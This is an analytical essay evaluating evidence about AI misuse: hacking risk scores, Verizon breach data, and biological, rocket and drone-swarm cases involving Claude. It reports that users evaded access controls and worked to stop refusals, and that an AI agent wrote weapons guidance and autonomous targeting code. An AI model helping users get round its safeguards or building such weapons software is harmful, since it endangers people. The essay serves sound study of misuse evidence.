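Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which is the sum of three components. Threat contributes up to 35 points and covers the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, along with any outside intelligence. What they call vulnerability contributes up to 35 points and covers how much the model could contribute to the harm and how risky the interface is. Impact contributes up to 30 points and combines scores from Anthropic's classifiers with investigators' assessment of the actual or potential consequences.

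Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. Two invented cases show what difference adding them makes.

| Invented case | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working malware, no known victim | 28 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Clumsy break-in at a small shop | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 30 |

Multiplication gives the malware developer a score of zero, below the clumsy burglar, while addition puts the developer well ahead. The ranking from addition is more useful to investigators who want to ban the account before there is a victim. A real case like this would rarely get exactly zero for impact, because ARiES also counts potential harm. Guru and colleagues give another example, in which an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. Multiplication would again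 give zero because the user has no malicious intent, even though the model has produced something dangerous.

Because ARiES adds its components together, the score can't be read as a chance of success. An attack fails if any essential ingredient is missing, but in a sum, high points for one component make up for a zero in another. A skilled spy with an important target could in principle score 65 even if the model could contribute nothing. The score also leaves out the victim's defences, which strongly affect whether an attack works. In the traditional formula, "vulnerability" means the weakness of those defences, while in ARiES it describes the model and its interface. Guru and colleagues accept this limit and call the scores "measures of how concerning" a case is.

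The score also doesn't measure uplift. More than a third of the points describe the actor, and an expert with clear criminal intent would earn many of them without any help from Claude. Guru and colleagues still sometimes treat the score as a measure of uplift, as when they conclude that the actors who used Claude for more hands-on techniques got the most uplift.

### What the users wanted help with

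Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a short summary of the study, reports that 560 accounts (67 percent) used it to write malware. Around 65 percent used it to disguise files or code, and 84 percent to evade defences in some way.

Far fewer used it for the later stages of an attack. 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it for *lateral movement*, spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Lateral movement, gaining higher privileges, taking data out and causing damage together made up less than 9 percent of all observations.

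The 54 accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk actor, but some of the difference in scores may come from the scoring itself, because they list lateral movement among the activities that "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If using a technique adds points, accounts that use it will score higher by definition.

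Skill and the number of techniques, which investigators traditionally rely on, correlated only weakly with risk (0.28 and 0.27). Several low-risk accounts used more techniques than GTG-1002, which had the maximum risk score.

The interface made no measurable difference to the scores, even though ARiES gives more points for using the API and coding agents than for using the chat window. Either those extra points are few, or people who used only the chat window scored higher on something else. Guru and colleagues don't publish the component scores that would show which explanation is right.

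These totals are good evidence of which tasks hackers find Claude useful for, or at least keep asking it to do, but poor evidence of which tasks it does well. The 560 accounts that wrote malware may include many whose malware never ran. Lateral movement could be rare because Claude is bad at it, because safeguards block it, because attackers already have tools for it, or because most users never got into a network. Claude did move through victims' networks in GTG-1002's campaign, which is a reason to doubt the first explanation.

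### The rise in higher-risk accounts

The study's most quoted result is the rise in the share of accounts that scored medium or above, from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues say this suggests AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations more easily. Anthropic is more careful in its short summary, calling the evidence "consistent with" AI making attackers more of a threat.

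The difference is too large to be chance. If each half contained 416 accounts, about 139 were at medium risk or above in the first and 233 in the second. But Guru and colleagues don't say how many accounts each half contained, and a rising share of riskier accounts in a selected group doesn't show that the population it was selected from is growing. These figures therefore don't support their separate claim that the number of actors using AI for hacking is growing.

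The rise also involved almost no one at the top of the scale. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the American telecoms company's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, analyzes an earlier version of the same data, covering 793 actors over 11 months. Anthropic had rated fewer than 1 percent of them, at most seven, high or critical. So the jump consists almost entirely of accounts rated medium instead of low. The average score is 46.8 and nearly half the accounts are above the line between low and medium, so the line probably runs through the crowded middle of the scale, where a small change in scores moves many accounts across. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average rise of about six points would produce the whole jump.

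Several things other than a change in attackers' behaviour could have raised the scores:

- **Better detection.** Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025, about when the second half of the study began, and then improved its classifiers. It would have caught more users working inside victims' networks even if there were no more of them. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.
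- **New models.** Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of that September. A more capable model can earn more points for the same request, because the score includes how much the model could contribute. That would be evidence about the models, but not about a change in the people using them.
- **Changed products.** Claude Code earns more points than the chat window and leaves fuller logs. Eighty percent of the actors in the study misused it, but Guru and colleagues don't say whether that share rose during the year.
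- **Selection.** Anthropic included only well-documented accounts. If it became better at documenting serious cases, more of them would have qualified.
- **Changed scoring.** Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and Anthropic's classifiers supplied part of the impact score. If the company updated either during the year, two identical accounts could have received different scores.

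### How much selection it would take

We can calculate how large an effect detection and selection would need to have to explain the rise on their own. Let $H$ and $L$ be the numbers of higher-risk and low-risk hacking accounts on the service, where "higher-risk" means medium or above. Let $i_H$ and $i_L$ be the shares of each that end up in the study. Then

$$\frac{\text{higher-risk accounts in the study}}{\text{low-risk accounts in the study}}=\frac{H}{L}\times\frac{i_H}{i_L}$$

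This ratio was $0.335/0.665=0.504$ in the first half and $0.561/0.439=1.278$ in the second, about 2.5 times as high. If the mix of accounts on the service stayed the same, $H/L$ didn't change, so $i_H/i_L$ must have risen by the same factor.

Suppose the service has 1,000 low-risk hacking accounts and 504 higher-risk ones in each half-year. In the first half, 20 percent of each group enter the study, so it includes 200 low-risk accounts and 101 higher-risk ones. Higher-risk accounts make up about 33.5 percent of the study. In the second half, 20 percent of the low-risk accounts still enter, but about 51 percent of the higher-risk ones do, or 256 accounts. The higher-risk share of the study rises to 56.1 percent, although nothing about the users has changed.

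A 2.5-fold change is large but possible. An account has to be both detected and well documented to be included, so improvements in detection and documentation multiply. If Anthropic became 60 percent better at detecting serious cases and 60 percent better at documenting them, with no change for minor ones, the relative inclusion rate would grow 2.56 times ($1.6 \times 1.6 = 2.56$). If it grew only 1.5 times, a change in the mix of users would have to account for the rest of the rise. In the same invented service, the true share of higher-risk accounts would then have risen from 33.5 to about 46 percent, a little over half the published increase.

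Guru and colleagues cite changes in what users did as evidence of a real shift. Between the two halves, attempts to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 percent and automated data theft by 6.2 percent, while development of attack tools fell by 12 percent and phishing by 8.6 percent. But the techniques in the study would have changed in the same direction if Anthropic had simply caught more intruders. Guru and colleagues also describe the shift as subtle and say that the concentration on early stages of attack remained stable. A subtle change in activity alongside a large jump in risk category makes it more likely that the scoring, or where the line between low and medium risk was drawn, contributed to the jump.

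The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves. This is some evidence against the documentation explanation, because fuller records would probably have revealed more techniques per account.

Anthropic's overall ban totals are a reason not to assume that detection stayed constant. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), more than 16 times as many. The increase shows that enforcement, the number of users or both changed greatly. It doesn't show how many hackers there were, because the totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries. Anthropic overturned about 3 percent of the bans that users appealed in the first half of 2025 and reported a similar rate for the second half. The rate rose to about 11 percent in the first half of 2026, perhaps because Anthropic was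 banning different kinds of accounts or making more mistakes.

Some of the rise in risk is probably real, because models improved a great deal during the year, free attack frameworks made scaffolds easier to get, and Anthropic later found that GTG-1002's way of working had spread widely. But none of this shows how much of the 22.6-point rise came from attackers.

### What Verizon's report adds

Verizon relied on Anthropic for its data on AI misuse, so its report doesn't independently confirm the risk scores or the techniques, though it adds two comparisons with outside data.

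Verizon measured how unusual the techniques were by counting the known malicious programs and attack tools that MITRE lists as using each technique an actor worked on with Claude. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique with at most one known program or tool. Verizon concludes that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already know how to detect.

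This supports OpenAI's finding of no new tactics, with data on far more users and from a different company's models. But a catalogue of known techniques is poorly suited to finding new ones. Verizon acknowledges that the techniques it calls "rare" are seldom used, not novel. Guru and colleagues add that ATT&CK has no entry for an agent that runs a whole attack by itself, which made GTG-1002 stand out. Verizon's small percentage may also hide the cases that matter most for judging capability, since 2.5 percent of its 9,897 observations is nearly 250. And even when 55 existing programs use a technique, the person who asked Claude to write another may not have been able to write it alone.

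Verizon also compared how attackers used AI to get into networks with how intruders got in overall. Phishing made up 44 percent of the AI-assisted techniques for getting in, and exploiting software flaws made up 32 percent. But phishing was the way in for 16 percent of all breaches, the same as the year before, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. Better English might not be enough to fool more employees, though it could fool more private individuals, whom the report doesn't cover.

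If a method's share of breaches stays constant, that is weak evidence that AI has not made attacks more productive. If phishing caused 16 of 100 breaches one year and 32 of 200 the next, its share would stay at 16 percent while the number of phishing breaches doubled. AI could have made every method of attack more productive without changing any method's share.

Attackers exploited software flaws more often, and this was the most common way in, at 31 percent of breaches. That increase could have happened without AI, because Verizon also found that organisations were slower to fix their systems. They fully fixed only 26 percent of critical flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and the typical organisation had 50 percent more of them to fix.

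The dates don't match either. Verizon counted breaches between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, while its data from Anthropic run from March 2025 to February 2026. The periods overlap by only eight months, and most of the half-year in which risk scores rose came after Verizon's count ended. Verizon's breach figures therefore can't confirm or refute the trend. The next edition will be a better test, although victims will still seldom know whether their attackers used a model.

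### Data that would show more

Anthropic could answer many of the remaining questions without identifying anyone, because they concern totals.

| Data for each half-year | What the data would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Every ban for hacking, with its risk category | Whether choosing well-documented accounts produced the rise |
| Total number of users | Whether hacking became more common or only grew with the service |
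| The model version each account used | Whether similar users got more from newer models |
| The three component scores, recalculated with the same classifiers and the same grading model | Whether the users changed or the scoring did |
| Attempts, refusals and confirmed successes for each technique | How reliably the model could do the work |

A full list of bans would remove the bias toward well-documented accounts, but it would still omit every hacker Anthropic failed to detect. To deal with that, the company could run one fixed set of classifiers over the records it still holds from both halves and compare only the accounts those classifiers flag.

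Future studies will also have to allow for changes in the catalogue. Guru and colleagues used version 18 of ATT&CK, under which evading defences was the most common tactic. Version 19, released on 28 April 2026, splits that tactic in two (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). A study that used the new version without converting the old data could report a sharp fall in evasion caused only by the new labels.

Success rates would help most in judging what a model can do. Suppose the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement made 1,000 attempts in total. The study would report the same 54 accounts whether 600 attempts worked, which would make Claude a dependable tool for intruders, or only six did, which would make it an unreliable one.

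## Reading biological and weapons cases

Unlike intrusion logs, Anthropic's September 2026 cases on biological and conventional weapons seldom show whether the model's work succeeded, and none ends in a working weapon or a known victim.

The model also does a smaller part of the job than it can in an intrusion, which can take place entirely in software, because a virus or a rocket has to work in the physical world. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the think-tank's research on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long path. An attacker would still need materials, laboratory work and a way to turn the result into a weapon. Guerra adds that the risk of the whole path is very hard to test, so researchers rely on snapshots of parts of it.

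The purpose of the work is often unclear too, because the same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science, so even a complete record of their conversations might not have revealed what the work was for. But this uncertainty affects judgements of threat more than of capability, since a statistical plan for an experiment is equally hard to write whatever the experiment is for.

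### The five biological cases

Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and does not claim that the scientists meant any harm.

| Research | What Claude did | Evidence about capability |
|---|---|---|
| Virus research planned at a military institute | Gave no help with the blocked grant application; later edited the project's research papers | Editing |
| Avian influenza | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Routine research support from two weak models |
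| Poxviruses | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Fast drafting of a full research plan |
| Animal venoms | Helped build a catalogue of toxins and software for designing related molecules | Research programming, with no laboratory result |
| Toxins, for a national programme | Helped with computer-based design and progress reports | Research support, with no laboratory result |

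The research at the military institute continued after Anthropic's classifier blocked the application, so the scientists apparently didn't depend on Claude for it. They may have got similar help from another company's model.

In the influenza case, the classifiers kept the researcher away from Anthropic's stronger models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical and the uplift limited. But Anthropic counts help with "study ideation and design" as clerical, which many scientists would not. It also supports its judgement by noting that the finding fits what it already believed about these models. Investigators who expect little from a model may mistake good advice for routine help, so the case is only weak evidence of the two models' limits.

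The poxvirus application is the best evidence among the five cases that a 2026 model can do a scientist's work. Opus 5 wrote the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistical plan and the fallback strategies. The classifiers did not block the work, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. But an application only proposes experiments, and Anthropic doesn't report what any reviewer thought of it or whether anyone funded it. Anthropic also doesn't say how much material the customer supplied, and a virologist who pasted in years of notes would already have done much of the difficult thinking.

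The venom and toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. Refusals are therefore weak evidence of the model's limits in these two cases. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone made or tested the molecules, so we don't know whether the designs were any good.

Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state-linked scientists are doing dual-use research and routinely evade its access controls to use Claude, but not as evidence of imminent threats that Claude has made worse. It argues that evaluations can show a capability but not whether anyone would use it to develop a biological weapon. The cases partly fill this gap by showing real scientists using the model for sensitive work, though they don't confirm that any of it was for a weapon.

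Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, describes the users as "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The published cases don't establish that. According to The Next Web, Jacob Klein told the same newspaper that Anthropic did not know whether the virus research at the military institute was meant for a weapon. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks current chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biosecurity risk, according to Enikos' *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of another New York Times article. He is more concerned about future models built specifically for biological research.

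### A trial with novices

A randomised trial can supply the comparison these cases lack, because it gives a model to some people and withholds it from otherwise similar people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers.

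The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with access to models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five without (6.6 percent). If two more people in the first group had succeeded, it would have been ahead by 7.8 to 6.6 percent. The result is compatible with anything from a three-quarters reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase.

The trial had so little power because the tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds of success about 64 percent of the time.

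The other results suggest the models helped somewhat. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of them completed the step. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, it makes a several-fold increase unlikely for novices with those models.

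One reason for the small effect was bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and also found frequent errors. Many people had assumed that the main barrier was *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people get only by doing the work. Better models can't supply that skill, but they can give fewer wrong answers.

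Novices also get less out of a model than it can do alone. Hindustan Times compares scores on a test of practical virology problems. Leading experts averaged 22 percent, novices with models 28 percent, and the latest models on their own 55 to 61 percent. Newer models may account for some of the gap between the last two groups, but the novices would probably have scored higher if they had let the model answer by itself.

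### What 2026 models add for experts

Neither Hong and colleagues' trial nor Anthropic's cases show how much a 2026 model helps a trained scientist. The trial had a control group, but it tested novices with 2025 models. The cases involved working scientists, one of them with a 2026 model, but nobody did the same work without Claude for comparison.

Results for novices can't simply be applied to experts. Experts ask better questions and notice wrong answers, which should increase the benefit of using a model, but they also know much of what it would say, which should reduce the benefit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, finds mixed evidence and concludes that uplift may depend on the user's expertise. It cites a study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as novices with only the internet, a much larger effect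 than Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory. It also describes junior researchers who carried out successful gene-editing experiments with a model-based assistant.

Newer models might have changed the result for novices too. Rodriguez and colleagues show that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. That should remove one cause of failure, but laboratory work can fail even when the advice is correct.

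Anthropic has also become less confident. It says its tests clearly showed that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but it can't give the same assurance about today's models. This weakens the evidence that the models are safe without showing that they are dangerous. The trial included Opus 4, so it mostly covers a generation of models that Anthropic was less worried about.

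A trial with experts would be harder to run than the novice trial. METR (2026), a research organisation where one of the novice trial's senior authors works, points out that expert teams are hard to recruit, that success is hard to define in original research and that dangerous subjects need closer oversight. An expert trial would also need about 93 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in success from 50 to 70 percent. Its results could be out of date by the time it ended, since developers released four new frontier models during the novice trial.

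### A rocket and a drone swarm

Anthropic describes six conventional-weapons cases. Two of them come closest to showing whether Claude's work functioned outside a computer.

The cell in northern Yemen whose rocket test apparently failed had three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic version. Its engineers used Claude Code in place of software engineers to develop guidance software. They ran several instances at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests.

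The failed test is hard to interpret because a rocket can fail for many reasons besides its software. Anthropic doesn't say outright that Claude's code was on board, although the engineers' questions afterwards suggest that it was. Even if it was, the case doesn't show whether the code was good or bad.

The case is better evidence of what the engineers wanted from Claude. According to Anthropic, the people in its weapons-development cases already had expertise in their hardware and access to it. The cell seems to have gained programming labour. It had also built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude, so Anthropic's ban could cut off that labour but not the whole programme.

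In the Russian case, a small team, probably freelancers, set out to build a swarm of attack drones. They designed it so that a small language model on board could choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without a human decision. Claude Code wrote and tested software for the swarm and saved it in the team's project files. The team ran the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards, but Anthropic does not describe any flight. The team claimed to have Russian state funding, which Anthropic could not verify.

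Engineers use *technology readiness levels*, a nine-step scale that NASA developed, to describe how far a system has progressed. At level 1, someone has observed the basic principle. At level 4, the main parts work together in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works under realistic conditions, and at level 9 the finished system has worked in actual use. Anthropic rated the Russian team's systems on this scale. The work Anthropic describes, with real boards connected to a simulation, would fit roughly level 4. The Yemeni launch was an attempt at something like level 6 or 7, but it failed, so it doesn't show that the system reached that level.

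The level limits what anyone can claim about the model. The Russian case supports the claim that Claude can write parts of a drone system that run on the intended hardware in a laboratory, but not that it can build a drone swarm, because vibration, bad weather and jamming could still make the software fail. The scale doesn't measure how difficult a system is (an ordinary firework is at level 9) or who built it, so a high level wouldn't prove much about the model either.

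### Anthropic's tests of targeting and weapons software

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, built tests alongside these investigations and published them on the same day. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) measures how well models can find people from what they post online and write software for simulated drones. The models it covers include Kimi K3, an open-weights model that anyone can download.

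| Model | Median error, locating photos | Median error, locating users from posts | Drone hits, easiest setting | Drone hits, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 20.1 km | 70% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 20.9 km | 53% | 10% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 21.7 km | 80% | 20% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 31.3 km | 5% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 26.4 km | 15% | 1.6% |

For the photo test, models had to work out where 6,000 social media pictures were taken, without searching or using other tools. In an earlier study, the best players of GeoGuessr, a game about recognising places, had a median error of 151 km. The comparison is rough because the players could look around street scenes, while the models saw single photos of many kinds.

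In the other location test, models read a week of old posts by each of 1,697 users and guessed where the user lived. Always guessing New York gave a median error of 727 km. At least one model placed 135 users within a kilometre of home, but Anthropic attributed 23 of those guesses mostly to luck. Most of the remaining 112 users, about 7 percent of the total, had revealed their location by naming a street, a venue or a university building.

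In the drone test, a model wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. It had 12 launches in each trial, and after each launch it could study the result and revise its code. Each model made 540 launches across nine settings. The best of the models hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle most of the time, but none could consistently handle the hardest settings, such as those where the vehicle took evasive action.

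These scores vary so much between models that it is risky to apply them to the misuse cases. Opus 5 hit the target almost 30 times as often as Sonnet 5, and the Russian team started work in mid-May 2026, before Opus 5 was available. The scores therefore don't show how good the team's software was.

Anthropic calls the results a floor, because the models worked without the internet or a human engineer, and real weapons developers have both. But the floor applies only to simulated drones, whose camera images are much simpler than real ones. Anthropic also acknowledges that nothing substitutes for hardware testing and that it did not measure uplift directly.

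Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, describe a related benchmark in which models try to make a drone find and follow a person in an office. In simulation, Fable 5 matched or beat software written by a team of humans and coding agents on four of the five parts of the job. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the team's software did, but it flew at a wall that it had taken for a doorway and couldn't get from one room to another. The one part it had failed in simulation, building a map of the office, was enough to stop the mission.

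### What demand shows

With so few physical results, the users' behaviour matters more as evidence. People who pay for a model, hide who they are and come back after a ban probably find it useful. The influenza researcher reached Claude through a server in the United States, with an automatically generated username, and switched to Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. The developer of the virus-research platform wanted to keep virologists as customers and worked to stop Claude from refusing their requests.

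But people may find a model useful for something ordinary, such as editing English, and they may also be wrong about how much it helps. Hong and colleagues surveyed their participants in the second and eighth weeks. Over that time, those without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that theirs did. Participants who used the models more also did no better on the one task where the researchers could make that comparison. Demand from people who have never used a model for the work in question is therefore especially poor evidence.

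Demand is better evidence of a model's capability when it comes from people who have seen its results. The Yemeni engineers went back to Claude after the failed launch, which suggests they still thought it could help. But people can keep trusting a tool that has failed them, and the engineers may simply have used whatever source was closest.

The best-informed customers are probably rival AI developers. Since February 2026 Anthropic has reported new campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories to copy Claude's abilities. The largest, by operators affiliated with Alibaba, peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day. Unlike a criminal or a virologist, an AI laboratory can test its own model before and after training it on the copied answers, and would have little reason to continue on that scale if the model didn't improve. Such demand is good evidence that Claude is strong at the abilities being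 copied, mainly coding, reasoning and the use of tools. It is much weaker evidence about biology or weapons, although Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous abilities even when few of those answers concern dangerous subjects.
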